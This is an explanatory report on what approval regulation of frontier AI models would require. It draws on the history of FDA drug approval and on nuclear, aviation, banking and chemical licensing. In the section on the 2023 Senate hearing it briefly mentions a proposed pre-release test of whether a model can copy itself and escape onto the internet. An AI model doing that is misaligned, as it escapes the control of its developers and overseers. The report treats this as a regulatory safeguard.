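# What Licensing AI Models Would Require: Expert Regulators, Liability Law and an Industry Able to Comply

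## What is approval regulation, and what does it depend on?

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a risky product, and a government regulator uses the results to permit or forbid the next step, usually sale to the public. The best-known example is the approval of new medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts abroad. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and the heads of some AI companies have proposed similar treatment for the most capable general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. People in the field call the most capable models of the day "frontier" models.

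In medicine, a company typically develops a molecule and tests it on animals. It then runs trials on people, first in healthy volunteers to check for basic toxicity (Phase I) and then in patients to check safety and effectiveness (Phases II and III). It sends the regulator a very large dossier of results, and the regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, the regulator can still order more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

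The definition used here comes from *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. He and Carson Ezell treat the combination of mandatory tests and a veto as essential, because each strengthens the other. The regulator can dictate how a firm runs its trials because the firm needs the regulator's permission to launch. And since the regulator usually sets a higher standard for launch than the firm would set for itself, the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Most of the system's cost comes from those trials, and very little from the official decision. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, partly because of patents, so even a very profitable company has a long-term reason to behave well in front of the regulator that will judge its next application.

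Definitions differ on which step needs permission. An earlier draft of Carpenter's *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) referred only to experiments before marketing, while the published version covers any activity that follows the tests. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on aircraft certification, goes further and would require developers to get authorisation before they even train a model above a large threshold of computing power. This is because a thief could copy and run an unreleased model, whereas a drug that fails its trials does little harm if it is never sold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual approach in which developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments for them, and might eventually need approval in advance.

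### Neighbouring kinds of rule

Approval regulation is one form of licensing, which covers every rule that forbids an activity without permission, whether or not any testing has taken place. Several weaker kinds of rule look similar, and the AI debate often fails to distinguish them.

Registration lets the government know who is doing what. American arms makers must register with the State Department, but *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that registering gives them no right to export. They generally need a licence for that as well. Disclosure rules make firms hand over information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which his successor revoked, required developers to report certain test results for powerful models, but it did not provide for any approval decision based on those reports.

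An audit or inspection checks a firm's practice against a standard. The FDA regulates most food this way. Its staff inspect products, but a company does not generally need the agency's permission to launch a new one. Conformity assessment comes closest to approval. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to show that a high-risk AI system meets standards before they put it on the market. In most cases the company makes that assessment itself, so no official reviews the test results and decides whether the system can be sold.

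Official names are an unreliable guide to which schemes are licences. American pesticide "registration" is in effect a licence, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits in detail before it approves a use.

Licences also differ in whether they cover a product, a firm or a person. A vaccine licence covers a product. Aviation regulators license both products and firms. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes the type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, from the production certificate, which allows a manufacturer to build copies of it. A licence to practise law covers a person, who must pass examinations and usually a character check. AI proposals have taken all three forms. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed "dominant" companies, defined by their user numbers and sales. Guha and colleagues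 object that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT, so such a rule would not have covered the company before the release, when it mattered. Other groups have called for professional qualifications for people who build AI systems.

The remaining difference is that approval acts before release, while tort liability and fines for breaking a safety rule act afterwards. Tort liability is the duty, enforced through private lawsuits, to pay for harm one has wrongfully caused. Critics of AI licensing sometimes propose liability instead. Carpenter and Ezell reply that many regulated fields have both, and that a good case for one is not enough to reject the other.

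### Six conditions

What had to be true of medicine for approval regulation to work there? Carpenter and Ezell list six things.

1. An identifiable product. Everyone knows what the licence covers, whether that is a molecule or a medical device in the riskiest class. The law helped to draw these lines, with categories such as "Investigational New Drug". And because patients all take the same molecule, researchers can pool the experience of thousands of them.
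2. Identifiable firms. Drug development is expensive, a firm must put its name to a molecule in order to patent it, and one company, the "sponsor", prepares and files the dossier.
3. Tests that measure risk. In theory anything could go wrong with a drug. In practice regulators know where to look (the liver, for instance, on which many drugs place heavy demands), and trials produce enough cases to put probabilities on the harms.
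4. Observable testing. The regulator can see that a trial is happening. Any drug under study in the United States needs a recognised status with the FDA, and the hospitals and clinics that run trials answer to overseers of their own.
5. Observable development. It is hard to make and sell a medicine in secret. Insurers pay for listed products from recognised providers, which turns them into unofficial enforcers, and drug enforcement agencies pursue illegal manufacture. Food supplements and home-grown cannabis show that the net has holes.
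6. An industrial structure and social institutions that support the other five. There are many drug companies but not unmanageably many, and fewer still work on any one disease. Doctors and other health professions supply scientific standards and do some of the enforcing.

Even medicine only partly meets these conditions. Observation gets worse once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later firms had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up research.

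The list of six conditions comes from one industry, and Carpenter and Ezell call its contents "stylized facts". They did not compare countries or industries that had the conditions with others that lacked them, so we cannot tell from the list which of the six are necessary and which only help. The claim about industrial structure is the weakest. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works better with an oligopoly, a market with a few dominant firms, but they say they have no proof of it.

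Regulation also helps create several of these conditions. Trials are visible partly because the law makes firms register the drugs they study. Officials can understand banks and drug companies partly because rules have made these firms set up compliance departments, which produce data and deal with the agency. So an industry that fails one of the conditions today may fail it only because nobody has regulated it yet. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell thought the conditions might well be missing for frontier AI. They considered the greatest obstacles to be enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but added that none of this proved approval regulation was impossible.

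### The institutions around the regulator

In the American system, a doctor has to prescribe an approved drug, and both the doctor and the manufacturer know that a patient who is harmed may sue. Carpenter and Ezell observe that these arrangements developed alongside the FDA and to some extent independently of it. For AI, they leave open whether professions will emerge that regulate the use of models, whether tort law will put real constraints on developers, and whether the industry will be concentrated enough, and its firms large and organised enough, to comply with demanding rules.

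The phrase "professional regulators", which comes up often in this debate, can mean two different groups. One is salaried expert officials, such as the reviewers who read drug dossiers or the bank examiners, of whom US government agencies employed more than 60,000 in May 2022. The other is self-governing professions such as medicine and law, whose members control who may practise, set standards of conduct and discipline colleagues who break them. Carpenter and Ezell mean the second group when they write of "professionals that regulate use".

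Drug approval needs both expert officials and doctors. Officials judge whether a drug does enough good on average, across the patients in the trials, to be sold. The doctor judges whether a particular patient should take it, at what dose, and with which other drugs. Without doctors to make those decisions, even a regulator with excellent staff would have to foresee every use or ban products that are safe when used carefully. Doctors, in turn, would have to rely heavily on what manufacturers chose to tell them if there were no officials. In AI, the nearest equivalent of the prescribing doctor is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in a product or service. Carpenter and Ezell note that deployers often lack the expertise to test a model thoroughly, and lack access to the developer's private information about it.

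### How licensing entered AI policy

The idea of approval regulation for AI is older than ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt, a legal scholar, published "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017. The idea reached national politics on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned three witnesses about AI (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, specific tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. One of his examples was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. He said the scheme was meant for much more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, wanted an agency able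 to recall products and an FDA-style safety review before wide release, in which the developer would have to show that the benefits outweigh the harms. Senator Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence.

IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed and wanted existing agencies to enforce rules for particular uses of AI. When pressed, she accepted that those agencies were short of resources and powers. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether there were people qualified to run a new agency, and Altman offered to send recommendations.

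Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest early statement of the proposal. The paper had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It suggested a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and perhaps another to develop one, since a model can leak before release and a company can use one heavily in-house without releasing it. As precedents for control at the development stage, it cited the special certificate that experimental aircraft need to fly and the requirement that American laboratories register and accept inspections before handling the most dangerous pathogens. But it reserved licensing for activities with evidence of possible large-scale harm, said it would be excessive for the models of the day, and urged governments to invest in standards and tests first.

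In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page outline for a law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Developers of advanced general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent oversight body, and would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting to get one. The outline does not say that the body would judge each model on its test results, so under the definition above it is closer to licensing firms than to approval regulation, which Altman and Marcus had both described. It also included two of the supporting institutions, since it would have let people sue AI companies for harm and set strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff.

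The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best models anyone could download, cost under a million dollars. They expected malicious developers to ignore the law and thought licensing would gain a few years at most. They also thought it would entrench the largest companies and give them more influence over policy.

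The two sides conflict most directly over large companies. Kapoor and Narayanan count a concentrated industry among the harms of licensing, while for Carpenter and Ezell it may be one of the conditions that make licensing workable. If both are right, a licensing law would help create one of its own preconditions, and the public would be harmed by weaker competition. Medicine gives an idea of how expensive approval can be, since Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug or biological product to market.

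Other objections concerned the regulator. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single AI agency would duplicate or contradict existing ones. It recommended incident reports and third-party audits, which could inform a government about the risks without drastically expanding its own capacity. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw promise in making companies prove their case before release but feared "check-box certification", in which a firm completes the paperwork and little else changes.

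The US government has so far avoided approval regulation. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators, and according to the Hoover Institution, the order explicitly rules out being read as authorising mandatory licensing.

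## Which institutions made drug approval work?

Congress gave federal officials a veto over new medicines in stages between 1902 and 1962, usually soon after a product had killed or injured people. Doctors, pharmacists and medical scientists were already working before officials had this power, but much of the rest of the system, including how drug companies organise themselves, developed in response to it.

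### From honest labels to proof of benefit

The first federal licence for medicines covered only vaccines, antitoxins and similar biological products. In 1901 thirteen children in St Louis died after doctors gave them diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus. The next year Congress required manufacturers of biological products to obtain a federal licence and submit to inspection. The field was small, and bacteriologists already knew how to check a serum for contamination. A government laboratory that studied infectious diseases took on the work.

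Ordinary drugs were regulated much less strictly. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded products, as Agres recounts in *100 Years*, but a company could sell a new drug without approval. Officials had to find a bad product on the market and go to court. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels covered claims about a medicine's ingredients but not claims about what it cured. Congress banned false claims of cure the following year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

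Doctors had meanwhile built their own form of approval. In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, which examined drugs, published a list of those it accepted and barred the others from advertising in the association's journal. The states licensed doctors and pharmacists. But a manufacturer could ignore the council, and the public could buy most drugs, apart from narcotics, without seeing a doctor.

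In 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, in a liquid form that children would take, so it dissolved the drug in a toxic chemical relative of antifreeze. It did not test the result. Over 100 people died, many of them children, according to the FDA's history of the episode. Licensed doctors had prescribed the medicine to some of them. Chemists already knew enough to catch the poison, and the AMA's own laboratory identified it, but neither chemists nor doctors could make the company run a test. The government could barely prosecute, because the ingredients were exactly what Massengill had said they were, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The company's only offence was to call the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines containing ethanol.

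A bill to replace the 1906 Act became law in June 1938, after being stuck in Congress for five years. Manufacturers now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA's veto was still fairly weak, because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Companies submitted more than 13,000 applications between 1938 and 1962, according to OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation*, which is about two every working day. Despite this weak veto, the law changed who had to act first and created a new legal role, the "sponsor", who had to submit the application and answer for its contents. The sponsor need not be the firm that discovered the molecule, and Carpenter and Ezell describe sponsorship as an established part of how drug companies work today.

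Federal law also did much to give doctors control over access to drugs. Under rules the FDA wrote after the 1938 Act, manufacturers could choose whether to label a drug prescription-only, and they chose differently, so a pharmacist could find the same drug in both categories. In 1951 Congress passed an amendment, sponsored by two pharmacists, Carl Durham and Hubert Humphrey, that required a prescription for any drug that was habit-forming or unsafe to use without a practitioner's supervision. The states had already licensed doctors for decades, so Congress could give doctors this job without first creating a profession.

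The last big change followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. The safety veto of 1938 kept the drug from going on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed the application, kept sending it back as incomplete. But the applicant had also given samples to more than a thousand American doctors in the name of research, and the FDA had little control over that. The law of October 1962 tightened the rules for experiments on people and required the FDA to give its permission explicitly. It also required companies to prove that a drug was effective, although the thalidomide disaster had little to do with effectiveness. As in 1938, a bill was already before Congress, and the disaster won it enough votes to pass.

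The law required proof of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", a method Congress could hardly have required in 1938. A controlled trial compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who do not. Since the late 1940s, researchers had increasingly assigned patients to these groups at random, and statisticians had worked out how to tell a real difference from luck. Carpenter and Ezell, drawing on historical research, describe the FDA's standards as developing together with those of pharmacology and experimental science. Cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, did much to shape the agency's idea of testing in phases.

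Drug companies also changed, adding regulatory affairs departments that they had little reason to have before the agency existed. Their compliance staff work in these departments, which Carpenter and Ezell compare to translators for the agency.

### One drug, from first filing to side effects

A company developing a pill for high blood pressure first tests it on animals, then files an Investigational New Drug application, which sets out the chemistry, the animal results and the plan for the first human trial. The FDA has 30 days to object and can also halt a trial later. An ethics committee at the hospital or clinic must also approve the trial, even if the FDA has allowed it.

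In Phase I, a few dozen healthy volunteers take rising doses while doctors monitor their blood tests, and signs of liver damage may end the drug's development. Phase II tests the drug on perhaps a few hundred patients. The company often gives up at this point, because Phase III is the expensive part and a drug that has shown little effect is unlikely to repay the cost. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A committee of outside doctors and statisticians can review the results as they come in and recommend stopping the trial.

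Before the large trials start, the company and the FDA's staff agree on what would count as success. The AI Now Institute describes these "end points" as tailored to the disease and often quicker to measure than the outcome patients care about. For this pill, the end point can be blood pressure instead of strokes and heart attacks, which would take researchers years to count. The FDA sees the trials and their results at about the same time as the company, though in less detail.

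The company then files its dossier, and FDA chemists, toxicologists, doctors and statisticians review it. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, a study of applications the agency turned down at first between 2000 and 2012, sorts the problems into effectiveness, safety, manufacturing and labelling. The FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round of review, according to its preliminary figures for applications filed in the 2024 fiscal year. A study reported by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs staff, put the time from first clinical testing to approval at 9.1 years for 2008–2017, up from 7.8 years two decades earlier.

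When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves the label, which states who the drug is for, the dose and the known dangers. The label also limits what the company may claim in its advertising. Doctors may lawfully prescribe the drug for other uses, so control passes to people who can see the patient. The doctor may know that she is pregnant, which rules out several blood pressure drugs. The pharmacist may notice that another doctor has prescribed her a medicine that reacts badly with this one.

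Her insurer then decides whether to pay for the drug. Insurers keep a formulary, a list of the drugs they cover, typically with advice from committees of doctors and pharmacists. They can ask whether the new pill is any better than a cheap old one, which the FDA generally doesn't have to determine before approving a drug. An insurer can keep an approved drug from most of its customers by leaving it off the formulary.

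Some harms will still go unnoticed before approval because trials are too small to reliably detect rare ones. Suppose the pill causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people took it in trials. The chance that none of them had liver failure is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. Once a million people take the pill, about a hundred will have liver failure. Doctors can report such cases, the company must report serious ones, and the FDA searches electronic health records for patterns. The agency assigns this monitoring to a different office from the one that reviews applications, as the National Academies describe. Injured patients may also sue, which can reveal company documents.

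These checks work partly because the people involved want different things. An insurer saves money by refusing to cover a drug, and an ethics committee has no stake in its sales. But almost all of them rely on the same trial data, which the drug company paid for and collected. If those data are wrong, the doctor, the pharmacist and the insurer will probably all make the same mistake until patients start to fall ill.

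### Why companies want a good name with the FDA

Drug companies have reason to behave well because the same agency will judge their next product. According to Carpenter and Ezell, a good reputation can improve the odds of approval and shorten the wait. A shorter wait is valuable because patents run for a limited time. If a drug would sell $600 million a year under patent, each month of delay could cost about $50 million in protected sales. American law restores some of the lost patent time, but not always all of it.

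The FDA's ability to refuse a company's future products gives it power over matters where its formal authority is weak. The AI Now Institute counts this ability among the agency's strongest deterrents, alongside large fines. A company that hides a bad trial result to save one drug risks the credibility of its next five applications.

The argument comes mainly from economic models, but companies behave as if they believed it. Most of the company leaders and advisers interviewed for BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025) would discuss problems at the agency only anonymously, because they feared harming their current or future dealings with it. This is also a drawback of the arrangement, since the people who know most about the regulator's mistakes have a reason to keep quiet. The incentive should be weaker for a start-up with a single molecule, which may never file a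 second application.

### Who does the reviewing, and who pays

The FDA employed 16,602 people in February 2026, including those working on food, tobacco and medical devices, according to federal personnel data in FoodNavigator-USA's *Trump purge at FDA and USDA triggers food safety 'brain drain'* (2026). The centre that reviews most drugs had 4,888 staff at the end of 2025, and the centre for vaccines and other biological products had 1,122.

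Since 1992 the FDA has been funded partly by user fees from companies whose products it regulates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) puts the fees at $3.641 billion of the agency's $7.069 billion budget for fiscal year 2026, or just over half. In the human drugs programme they make up $1.813 billion of $2.498 billion, or nearly three quarters. The law sets conditions meant to ensure that the fees add to taxpayers' money instead of replacing it, but *FDA* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that most of the growth in the agency's funding between 2008 and 2024 came from fees.

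The fees for medical products come up for renewal every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with industry. In return for the money, it promises to meet review deadlines and hiring targets. Psychiatric Times' *Last Minute Drug Approvals Linked to Postmarket Safety Issues* reports a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* which found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Reviewers may have rushed to meet the deadline, or drugs with doubtful evidence may take longer to review and so end up close to the deadline more often.

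Both centres have shrunk since 2025, when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. The drug centre had 6,044 staff at the start of October 2024 and 19% fewer by the end of 2025. The biologics centre's staff fell 18% from 1,373 over the same period. These counts come from the hiring tables in the FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation*. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the agency, cites a government figure showing that the whole FDA had 4,550 fewer staff by April 2026, a fall of almost 22%.

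Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said that the layoffs of April 2025 had spared scientists, reviewers and inspectors. But the agency had dismissed the people who booked inspectors' travel and those who negotiated the user fees, and it soon had to rehire some of them. PharmaVoice reported that many experienced managers also took an early-retirement offer. According to Pallone's letter, the FDA used drug companies' fees to help pay for severance, which raised its reported payroll under the main drug fee programme from $918 million to $972 million in the year of the cuts.

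The FDA has been slow to rebuild. According to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, it planned to hire 3,200 reviewers and investigators, had hired about 350 by May 2026, and still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November. It has had no permanent commissioner since Makary left in May. The White House withdrew its nominee for lack of Senate support, and Gardner (2026), in *The week in charts*, reported at the start of December that another leadership change was under way.

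The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* describes an Endpoints News analysis of all 53 novel drugs approved in 2025, which found that reviewers had met nearly all their deadlines. This is evidence against the gloomier predictions, but the sample leaves out applications that were refused or still waiting, and a review can be on time but careless. The company leaders who spoke to BioCentury said that meetings had become slower and advice on early and mid-stage trials had become worse, with small companies suffering most. Drugs take years to get from those trials to a decision, so bad advice given in 2025 may not show up in approval figures until around 2030.

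### After approval, the FDA's hold weakens

Many approvals come with an order or a promise to do further research. The record for drugs approved in 2008 was poor. After five years, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 studies and submitted another 8 for the agency to review, leaving 51 outstanding (Moore and Furberg, *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, 2014).

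Until about 2008, the FDA had few powers to make companies study a drug after its approval. Companies had agreed to do roughly 90% of the post-approval studies of 1990–2004, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. A law that took effect in March 2008 let the agency require studies of serious safety risks, and it can now fine companies that fail to do them.

The newer figures show little clear improvement. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* covers 316 studies that the agency required in the 2018 fiscal year. By September 2024, companies had fulfilled 35% of them and were late with 24%. The agency had released them from another 20%, for example because the study was no longer feasible. Companies had fulfilled 69 of the 100 studies from the same year that they had agreed to do without being required to. The required studies include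 trials in children, which often cannot start until other safety results are in, so the gap does not show that requiring a study makes companies less likely to complete it. The report also counts a study as late by its original timetable, even if the FDA has since accepted that it needs more time.

These figures count against the idea that companies will do nearly anything to please the regulator. Most companies that owed these studies had other drugs to get approved, yet many still neglected the work. They probably judged, correctly, that the FDA would not delay a promising new medicine over a late study of an old one. The AI Now Institute argues that the agency has the most influence before a drug enters the market, when the company needs its permission, and much less afterwards. Finishing a study may only reveal problems with a product the company is already selling.

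Late studies matter more if approval rests on less evidence. The study that RAPS reported found that at least two pivotal trials (the large trials meant to settle whether a drug works) supported 80.6% of new approvals in 1995–1997 and 52.8% in 2015–2017. But the total number of patients studied hardly changed, so the main loss is in independent confirmation.

### Which supports came before the veto

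By 1938 the United States had licensed doctors and pharmacists, pharmacologists who could test a chemical for toxicity, and a federal agency that had inspected drugs for about thirty years. The AMA's council had shown that experts could judge products one at a time. Randomised trials came later, after the agency gained the power to block unsafe drugs but before the law required proof that drugs worked.

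The sponsor, the investigational filing, the regulatory affairs department and the modern form of the prescription-only category all grew out of drug approval law. So did the large staff of reviewers, which depends on fees that began 54 years after the regulator gained its veto over new drugs. Insurance formularies developed separately, mainly because insurers wanted to control their spending.

Testing methods seem to have been the hardest of these institutions to do without. Congress required proof of safety when pharmacologists could supply it, and proof of benefit once statisticians and doctors had worked out how to compare treatments fairly. Professions mattered too, although they had failed to stop Massengill on their own. The organisations that now make the system run smoothly could come later. The narrow licence created by the 1902 law needed even less, and worked with one laboratory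 and a handful of manufacturers. However, this is the history of one industry in one country, and a different order might have worked as well.

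## What do nuclear power, aviation, banking and chemicals show?

In the United States, a company also needs federal permission to run a nuclear reactor, sell a new airliner or make a new industrial chemical, and a bank needs a charter to take deposits. These four regimes have had very different results, so comparing them helps to distinguish what licensing needs in general from what happened to suit drugs.

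### Nuclear power

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1956 its chairman told Congress that he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, although the AEC was still reviewing whether to allow construction. The AEC's expert advisers found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. The AEC allowed construction anyway, and some of the fuel later melted, though no radiation escaped. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes this episode and the staff shortage that followed. In the 1960s the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970.

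By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was doing both, and one critic compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse. President Nixon, facing an oil crisis, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants. Congress made the new NRC responsible for safety and gave promotion to a forerunner of the Department of Energy.

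The split did not change attitudes quickly. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation got out. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but according to the NRC's own short history of nuclear regulation, nobody had put the information together or passed it on. President Carter's inquiry, the Kemeny Commission (1979), found that the old AEC attitude had survived. The commission also thought that the volume of rules led companies to concentrate on meeting them instead of on safety.

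Reactor operators need individual licences, and the crew at Three Mile Island had them. The licences were little help because regulators and the industry had mainly expected a serious accident to begin with a large pipe breaking. After the accident, the NRC made operators' training and examinations more demanding, placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and opened an office to study operating records.

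Companies soon complained of the opposite problem. The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In a survey that utilities commissioned in 1994, 41% of plant employees reported retribution for refusing NRC requests, some of which went beyond the rules. In 1997 Congress's auditors accused the agency of tolerating declining performance at some plants, and in 1998 a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third. In 2000, 25 years after it began, the NRC introduced an inspection system that grades each problem by its importance to safety. Both the industry and a prominent critic praised the new system.

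Hiring ahead of demand also caused problems. The NRC grew from 3,100 staff in 2005 to more than 4,000 in 2010 to prepare for a wave of new reactors. Companies applied to build 28, but cheap gas and a recession ended the boom, and construction started on only four. The agency began to shrink in 2014.

The NRC is now less independent. Under the 1974 law, a president may remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first sitting commissioner a president had removed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. An order Trump issued that February had already ended the NRC's exemption from White House review of its rules, and in May he ordered the agency to rewrite them wholesale.

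### The industry's own inspectors

After Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), it has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million, mostly from dues, and around 375 staff, some of them on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. It expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

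INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5, and its findings affect what the owner pays for insurance. It keeps its reports confidential so that employees will speak frankly, but shares them with the industry's mutual insurer. If it learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC finds out. When a company ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Some companies resisted during the first five years, and the industry responded by giving INPO more authority, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

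Utilities put up with this because they believe that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. American reactors ran at just over 60% of capacity in the 1980s and above 90% by 2000. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for that improvement, because the NRC was also stricter in those years and owners earned more when their plants ran more. Both INPO and the NRC also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

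In an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh had a reason to praise it, since he was using the industry's strong safety culture to justify the government's plan for fewer federal inspections. But joining INPO is voluntary, and of nine companies in a government programme to test new reactor designs, only one had joined its scheme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. INPO was in talks with many other newcomers, and insurers may eventually push them to join.

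### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, factories and each finished plane, and licenses airlines, pilots and mechanics. It has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Under a system introduced in the 2000s, Boeing chose and managed these employees. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people in the Boeing unit that did this work.

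Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had received information about the software in fragments, spread among separate groups, so its staff had trouble seeing what the changes meant.

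The House transportation committee was harsher in its September 2020 report. It found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about safety problems and not told the agency. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of these employees said they had perceived potential "undue pressure". The committee found that FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request.

Pilots could not make up for these failures, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilot manual. The company had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 would need no simulator training for the new one. Even a well-trained doctor would be in much the same position if a drug's label left out a known danger.

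Congress kept delegation after the crashes. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and penalises managers who interfere with them.

*Certified Safe* reports that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the people killed in the 737 MAX crashes, because they were flying with foreign airlines. A mid-air collision near Washington in January 2025 killed another 67 people. Flying is still remarkably safe, but good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contribute to this, so the record alone is weak evidence that certification works.

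### Banking

A charter licenses a bank as a firm, and regulators do not normally approve each product it sells. A bank can become dangerous without launching anything new, so supervisors watch it continuously. They permanently assign examiners to the largest banks and collect accounts every quarter. Carpenter and Ezell note that these accounts cover hundreds or thousands of indicators, including what a bank's parent company spends on consultants and outside lawyers.

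Carpenter and Ezell's figure of more than 60,000 government bank examiners is far too high. It comes from a labour-statistics category, "financial examiners", that also includes people who check compliance for private employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Examiners* (2026) counts 70,000 of them in 2025 but puts only 10% in the federal government and 8% in state governments, or about 12,600 people. The Federal Reserve, which the Bureau lists separately, had another 2,250 in May 2023. The government total is therefore probably around 15,000, and some of those examiners oversee insurers or investment firms instead of banks. Lenders and related businesses employ about twice as many, so banking supervision relies heavily on staff whom the banks pay.

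A stress test calculates whether a financial firm would survive an imagined shock. Carpenter and Ezell mention that the tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They cite research by the economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies with their own regulator. That regulator had also left its formula for predicting defaults unchanged for years. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008.

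Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its supervisors knew about many of its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed and that officials had been too slow to force it to act.

### Chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. It must submit any safety data it already has but does not generally have to run tests first. Congress's auditors reported in the 2000s that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. EPA scientists mostly estimate the danger by comparing the new molecule with similar ones they know more about.

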